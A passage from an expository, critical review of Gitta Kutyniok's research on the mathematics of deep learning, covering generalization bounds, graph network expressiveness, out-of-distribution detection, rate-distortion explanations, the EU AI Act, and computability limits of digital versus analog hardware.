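This argument doesn't work directly for classifiers, because their output jumps from one label to another. Von Berg and colleagues replace smoothness with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different label. They prove that if a classifier fits noisy data better than any network in its class could fit the true source, its stability is at most √(p/(nd)), up to constants. With as many parameters as examples and 784 pixels, √(p/(nd)) is 1/28, compared with an input length of about 1. High stability therefore again requires about n × d parameters.

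The same theory offers a better generalization bound, of about √(p/(nd)) divided by the stability. For the same 60,000 images and a network with 470,000 parameters and a stability of 0.5, the bound is about 0.2 without constants, whereas √(p/n), which resembles the classical bound, is 2.8. Large networks can therefore do well on new data if they are stable, which partly answers Kutyniok's fourth question, about overfitting. But nobody has shown that gradient descent tends to find stable classifiers, and the bound is still uniform over a class. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether Nagarajan and Kolter's objection applies to it.

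The team trained networks of increasing width to at least 99% training accuracy. Stability increased with width and followed the same general trend as test accuracy, while the size of the weights did not track accuracy as closely. Test accuracy on the color photographs was only around 50%, so these networks were not strong classifiers. The team measured stability by searching for small changes to the input that alter the label. This search can miss even smaller changes, so it may overstate stability. Stability is also an average, so it cannot guarantee that a network will still recognize a particular stop sign with stickers on it.

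### When a more expressive architecture does worse

Graph neural networks take networks of connected points as input, such as molecules, and update each point using information from its neighbors. Much research has tried to make them more expressive, meaning able to tell more graphs apart. *Graph Representational Learning* (Maskey, Paolino and colleagues, 2025), another paper from Kutyniok's group, examines when this helps.

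The experiment used 3,000 random graphs, each labeled according to whether it had more triangles and four-point cycles than the median. Every model reached more than 99% accuracy on the training graphs. On new graphs of one type, a basic model scored 84.9%, and a model given counts of cycles of up to four points scored 97.9%. Adding counts of cycles of up to seven points lowered the score to 96.6%. The most expressive model scored 84.5%, no better than the basic one.

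Their theorem gives a likely reason. It bounds the test error by the training error plus two terms. One grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the number of training graphs. The other grows with the distance between the test graphs and the training graphs, measured by the features the model can distinguish. This distance is larger for a model that can detect irrelevant differences, so the best architecture is just expressive enough for the task.

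This is one of the more concrete answers to Kutyniok's second question, about which aspects of an architecture matter. Applying it requires knowing which features determine the label, and people often don't. The bound is also far too loose to predict an error rate, which can't exceed 1. Maskey and colleagues report values of around 10⁴, compared with 10¹⁶ for older bounds, and present the bound as a qualitative guide. The group's bounds in the SIAM Journal on Mathematics of Data Science (2025) apply to graphs generated from graphons, random models that specify how likely any two points are to be connected. According to Maskey and colleagues, these bounds are tighter than classical ones but need stronger assumptions about the data, and they do not directly cover the more expressive models.

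### Unfamiliar inputs

The VC bound and the robustness bounds assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. Many safety failures happen when this assumption is false, for example when a self-driving car drives in snow for the first time or a hospital replaces its scanner. von Berg and colleagues state that their results give no explicit error bounds for such changes. The graph bound does allow test graphs to differ from training graphs, and it grows with the distance between them. On real datasets, accuracy fell as that distance grew. But the theorem still assumes that the relation between graphs and labels stays the same.

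Another option is to detect unfamiliar inputs and handle them separately, for instance by sending an unusual scan to a radiologist. *GradPCA* (2025), also from Kutyniok's group, detects them using gradients, the derivatives that make up the neural tangent kernel. In a well-trained classifier, the gradients for familiar inputs lie close to a few directions. The method finds these directions with principal component analysis and treats an input as unfamiliar if its gradient points elsewhere. This structure develops as the kernel adapts to the classes during training, so the method depends on a change that the theory of fixed kernels leaves out.

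GradPCA works only for classification, and it may need to store about one gradient per class. For a network with 10 million parameters and 1,000 classes, that is 10 billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. GradPCA also assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual gradients. If an unfamiliar scan produces an ordinary gradient, the method will miss it, and none of the bounds that assume new data come from the same source as the training data will apply to the network's answer.

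## Explainability and the limits of computation

In 2022 Kutyniok still considered explainability, the fourth thread of the survey, a wide open field for mathematicians. Kutyniok's search for guarantees here has also led to the more basic question of what digital computers can calculate at all.

### Rate-distortion explanation

Most explanation methods give each part of the input a relevance score. Rate-distortion explanation (RDE), which Kutyniok helped develop, begins with a definition: the relevant features are the few that are enough to keep the network's output nearly unchanged. The method keeps at most ℓ features, replaces the rest with random values, and chooses the features for which the output changes least on average. In symbols, it looks for the mask s that minimizes

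E[ d( Φ(x), Φ(s ⊙ x + (1 − s) ⊙ v) ) ], where s has at most ℓ ones.

Here Φ is the network and x is the input. The mask has a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for each to replace, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. v is the list of random replacements, d measures the change in the output (for example, as a squared difference), and E is the average over v. The name comes from rate-distortion theory, which deals with lossy compression.

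Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 for the input (1, 1, 0). The best pair of features to keep is 1 and 2. Replacing the third with a random bit gives an error of 0, because the output doesn't depend on x₃. If only feature 1 is kept and the others are random, x₂ is 0 half the time, so the error is 1/2. If only feature 3 is kept, x₁ and x₂ are both 1 a quarter of the time, so the error is 3/4.

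The answer also depends on how the replacement values are chosen. If features 1 and 2 always agree in real data, and the random values respect this, then keeping feature 1 also fixes feature 2, so keeping feature 1 alone gives an error of 0. Independent random bits instead test the network on inputs such as (1, 0, 0), which never occur in real data. Kutyniok mentions versions of RDE with replacements that are closer to real data, but someone still has to choose them.

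### Why the best explanation is hard to find

There are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 pixels from a 28 × 28 image. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, including Kutyniok, showed that there is probably no general shortcut for searching through such choices. They considered classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and asked whether some set of at most k features preserves the output with at least a given probability. This problem is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, so it is as hard as any problem in that class. According to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), which introduced the method, researchers assume this class is significantly harder than NP.

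There are a huge number of feature sets to search, and checking even one requires counting how often the output stays the same, over a number of cases that doubles with every feature left out of the set. The difficulty of checking mostly disappears if a small margin of error is acceptable. For example, about 1,000 random trials are enough to distinguish a probability of at least 0.9 from one of at most 0.8 with 99% confidence.

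The search remains hard even then. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any fixed positive number. Keeping every feature gives a set at most d times the smallest size, and roughly speaking, no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result.

These are worst-case results, and they don't show that a typical trained network is this hard to explain. The difficulty also depends on the type of model. For decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions, *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the problem is in NP, meaning that a proposed answer can be checked quickly. This is probably because one can add up the probabilities of a tree's branches directly. The paper still conjectures that finding the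 smallest set is hard.

In practice, researchers let each entry of the mask take any value between 0 and 1, and add a penalty of λ times the sum of the entries. Gradient descent can then adjust the mask. The toy classifier can accept fractions if it is written as x₁x₂. With λ = 0.2, the best scores are about 0.84, 0.84 and 0, which correctly pick out the first two features. With λ = 0.5, all three scores are 0. The explanation therefore depends partly on the user's choice of λ, and a score of 0.84 can't simply be read as a probability. For a real network, gradient descent may also miss the best mask.

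### CartoonX, ShearletX and learned features

A scatter of relevant pixels is hard to interpret. CartoonX therefore applies the mask to an image's wavelet coefficients, so the explanation consists of edges and smooth regions. Kutyniok's survey shows how this can suggest which features led a network to misclassify an image. In tests published in 2022 by Stefan Kolek, Kutyniok and others, CartoonX preserved the network's output better than competing methods while using fewer coefficients.

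ShearletX, published in 2023 by largely the same team, uses shearlets instead. The team defined artifacts as edges that appear in an explanation but not in the image, and proposed a score for how much relevant information an explanation packs into a small space. ShearletX did better than earlier mask-based methods on these measures. However, the measures were the team's own choice and don't show whether a doctor would understand the network any better.

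These methods answer only a small part of Kutyniok's sixth question, about which features deep networks learn. They find what is sufficient for one output, in terms of pixels, wavelets or shearlets chosen beforehand. Very different networks can have the same explanation. For instance, a classifier that takes a majority vote of three bits also outputs 1 on (1, 1, 0), and its best pair is also features 1 and 2. It therefore gets the same explanation as the earlier classifier, although the two disagree on (1, 0, 1). To find out what a network has learned, one would have to examine many inputs, and probably its inner layers too.

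### Reliable explanations and the law

In the 2024 version of the *Harvard Data Science Review* essay, Kutyniok argues that an explanation can satisfy a legal requirement only if the method behind it is reliable, a condition people often ignore. Kutyniok therefore prefers methods with a theoretical basis, either in information theory, like RDE, or in game theory, like Shapley values. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over every possible order of revealing the features. In the toy case, revealing all the features raises the probability of the correct output from 1/4 to 1, and features 1 and 2 each get half of the increase, or 3/8. Because RDE identifies which features are enough and Shapley values divide the credit among features, a theoretical basis doesn't determine which explanation a person should get.

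In a September talk, *From Mathematical Guarantees to Computational Limits of AI Interpretability*, Kutyniok (2026) addressed the problem that explanations can look convincing without containing meaningful information about the model. She asked which properties an explanation should have, and how far anyone can compute or verify them. She described a method with guarantees, including conditions under which explanations are consistent with the original data, and then discussed how the choice of analog or digital computing limits interpretability.

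Kutyniok also argues in the essay that automated certification under the EU AI Act requires mathematical definitions of terms such as "right to explanation". Without them, she argues, companies could interpret the terms to suit their economic interests. For certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect people, Article 86 of the Act gives them a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this right from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems.

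Kutyniok is right about automation, since a program can only check a condition that someone has stated exactly. But the Act's wording covers more than input features. The role of an AI system in a loan decision includes how much weight the bank's staff gave to its output, which RDE doesn't measure. Whether an explanation is clear also depends on who reads it. LMU's *Publications* page lists a 2025 white paper on explainable AI, co-written by Kutyniok, with a German subtitle about what to explain, for whom and for what purpose. A company might satisfy a formula with an explanation that helps nobody, and courts can apply words like "meaningful" case by case without a formula.

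Kutyniok wants precise rules for AI but has doubts about their timing. In DAAD's *AI made in Europe*, an interview from April 2025, Kutyniok accepted that Europe had perhaps been "somewhat too hasty" in restricting AI before anyone could predict its development. Kutyniok added that trustworthy AI could become a European advantage, and suggested certifying open-source models. By December 2025, Kutyniok was also calling for measurable criteria to guide the decisions of AI agents, according to *Gitta Kutyniok Featured in VDI Nachrichten on AI Ethics*, a notice from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML). Such criteria are straightforward to define for a spending limit but much harder for a requirement such as acting in the user's interest.

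### What no Turing machine can compute

A Turing machine is an idealized digital computer that has unlimited time and memory and makes no errors. It has to approximate numbers that have infinitely many digits. For example, it computes √2 if it can return a fraction as close to √2 as anyone requests. To compute a function, a single program must approximate the function's value to any requested accuracy for every permitted input. The program may read as many digits of the input as it needs, but it must eventually stop and return an answer. If no program can do this, the function is not Turing-computable, however fast the hardware is.

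Kutyniok proved such a result for inverse problems, which include reconstructing CT images, in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022). Her coauthors were Holger Boche, an information theorist at the Technical University of Munich, and Adalbert Fono, a mathematician at LMU. A matrix A describes how an unknown image x produces measurements y. Basis pursuit, a common method, picks the x whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values among those for which Ax is within ε of y. For any ε below 1/4, no Turing machine can come within 1/4 of a solution for every A and y, even if the size of A and y is limited.

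A small example shows why. Let y = 1 and ε = 0.1, and let A consist of two numbers, so that x also has two entries. To bring Ax up to 0.9, the solution uses only the entry of x that multiplies the larger number in A. If A is (0.5, 0.5) with a tiny amount added to the first number, the solution is almost exactly (1.8, 0). If the tiny amount is added to the second number instead, the solution is almost exactly (0, 1.8). These solutions are about 2.5 apart, however tiny the added amount is.

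A program given the input A = (0.5, 0.5) reads finitely many digits of each number and then answers. Increasing either number by an amount too small to change those digits leaves the answer unchanged. But the correct solutions for the two altered inputs are about 2.5 apart, so the answer is off by at least 1.2 for one of them.

Boche and colleagues use a more elaborate proof that also rules out a weaker notion of computability:

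1. For each computer program, they construct a matrix. If the program stops after q steps, they add 2^(−q) to one of its numbers. If the program never stops, they add nothing.
2. Anyone can calculate this matrix to any accuracy. If the program is still running after 100 steps, for instance, the added amount is less than 2^(−100), so leaving it out is accurate enough.
3. A good enough solver would give clearly different answers in the two cases, and would therefore reveal whether the program ever stops.
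4. No algorithm can determine this for all programs, as Turing showed in 1936, so no such solver exists.

### What the result means for real networks

The theorem concerns a single algorithm for all matrices of a given size. A hospital scanner has one known matrix, and Boche and colleagues acknowledge that the general task is much harder than solving one fixed inverse problem. The theorem applies equally to classical solvers and neural networks. An iterative method may converge to the right image, but no general rule can determine when it is close enough to stop.

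In the tiny case, the two solutions are almost equally good by the method's criterion, since the entries sum to about 1.8 in both. In a 2023 survey with Aras Bacho and Boche, Kutyniok notes that for a number of optimization problems, the best achievable value is computable but the solution is not. A digital computer may then find an image that is nearly optimal but far from the optimal one. The difference could matter a great deal to a patient, but the underlying problem is that the criterion barely distinguishes between the two images.

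Boche and colleagues also show that the failure occurs for well-conditioned problems, where small changes to the input should have small effects. However, their condition number for the solutions measures the distance to the nearest solution after an extremely small change. At an exact tie, every mixture of the two solutions is also a solution, so one is always nearby and the condition number doesn't capture the jump between the two.

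They studied only basis pursuit and a related method, the lasso. They think it highly unlikely, but possible, that a completely new approach could avoid the limits. A network's output may be very close to the truth even though no algorithm can confirm that it is. They also say the limits may be unrelated to the instabilities of today's networks.

### Quantization

In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024), Boche, Fojtik and colleagues extended the results to classifiers. If two classes of real-valued inputs touch, no Turing machine can classify every input correctly, because it may need infinitely many digits to tell which side of the boundary an input is on. Classes with a gap between them can be easy to tell apart. For example, if one class is the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other is those between 2 and 3, comparing the input with 1.5 is enough.

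Boche and colleagues also prove that when the true function is not computable, a system cannot, in general, detect its own mistakes and signal for help. But a system can be more careful than necessary. To judge whether a number is positive, it can measure the number to within 0.001 and signal for help whenever the result is within 0.001 of zero. It would sometimes signal unnecessarily, but it would never answer wrongly. This method requires knowing where the boundary is, and nobody knows that for photographs of stop signs.

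Training has a similar limit. No learning algorithm can exactly recover every network of a given architecture from examples of that network's outputs. An algorithm can do this if a small error on the training examples is acceptable, and limiting the weights extends its guarantee to inputs near those examples. Boche and colleagues say the algorithm is for theoretical analysis and is usually not practical.

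Quantization, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits, removes most of these obstacles. A program can compare two rounded numbers exactly, so it can detect ties. When weights and data are quantized, an algorithm can always find a network that fits the training examples exactly. Any classifier on a bounded set of quantized inputs is also computable, because a program can store the right answer for every input.

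A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, so some program labels all of them correctly. Non-computability therefore can't explain why stickers on a stop sign fool a network. But computability in this sense does not make a network reliable. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ grayscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, far too many to store an answer for each.

Boche and colleagues warn that if a continuous problem is not computable, no algorithm can always tell whether the rounded version gives nearly the same answer. They think guarantees are possible mainly when the original task is discrete. This is a reasonable reply for CT, where the body is continuous and the rounding comes later.

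### The case for analog hardware

A Blum–Shub–Smale machine avoids the problem by storing real numbers exactly and comparing them in a single step. It can therefore determine which of the two numbers in A is larger, or that they are equal, and return a correct solution. Kutyniok infers in the essay that "truly reliable AI might only be possible" if analog hardware, such as neuromorphic chips (which imitate the brain), supplements digital computers. She reasons that digital hardware cannot guarantee accurate results for some tasks, and that a Blum–Shub–Smale machine, which is a model of analog hardware, can perform some of them.

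The last step of the argument is the weakest. In the paper on inverse problems, Boche and colleagues themselves point out that the limits return if a Blum–Shub–Smale machine receives only approximate inputs. Measurements are always approximate, and physical analog devices add noise. A device accurate to one part in a thousand cannot distinguish 0.5 from 0.5001, whereas an ordinary digital computer can distinguish numbers near 0.5 that differ by about 10⁻¹⁶. A real analog chip could easily do worse than a digital computer on the task that motivates the argument.

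In their 2023 survey, Kutyniok, Bacho and Boche concede much of this. They describe the positive results as "entirely theoretical", say that builders of analog devices must overcome numerous physical limitations, and leave open whether the results hold for a broader class of inverse problems. They also explain that digital quantum computers can't compute anything an ordinary Turing machine can't, because a Turing machine can simulate them, though perhaps very slowly. They nevertheless conclude that the next generation of AI needs both digital and analog quantum computing. For digital quantum computers, the survey supports this only on grounds of speed.

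The word "might" in the essay matters because the theorems show that some guarantees are impossible on digital hardware, but not that real analog hardware can provide them, or that a reliable stop-sign detector needs them. Kutyniok has another reason for wanting neuromorphic chips: training AI on today's processors uses a lot of energy. That argument doesn't require a chip to store real numbers exactly.
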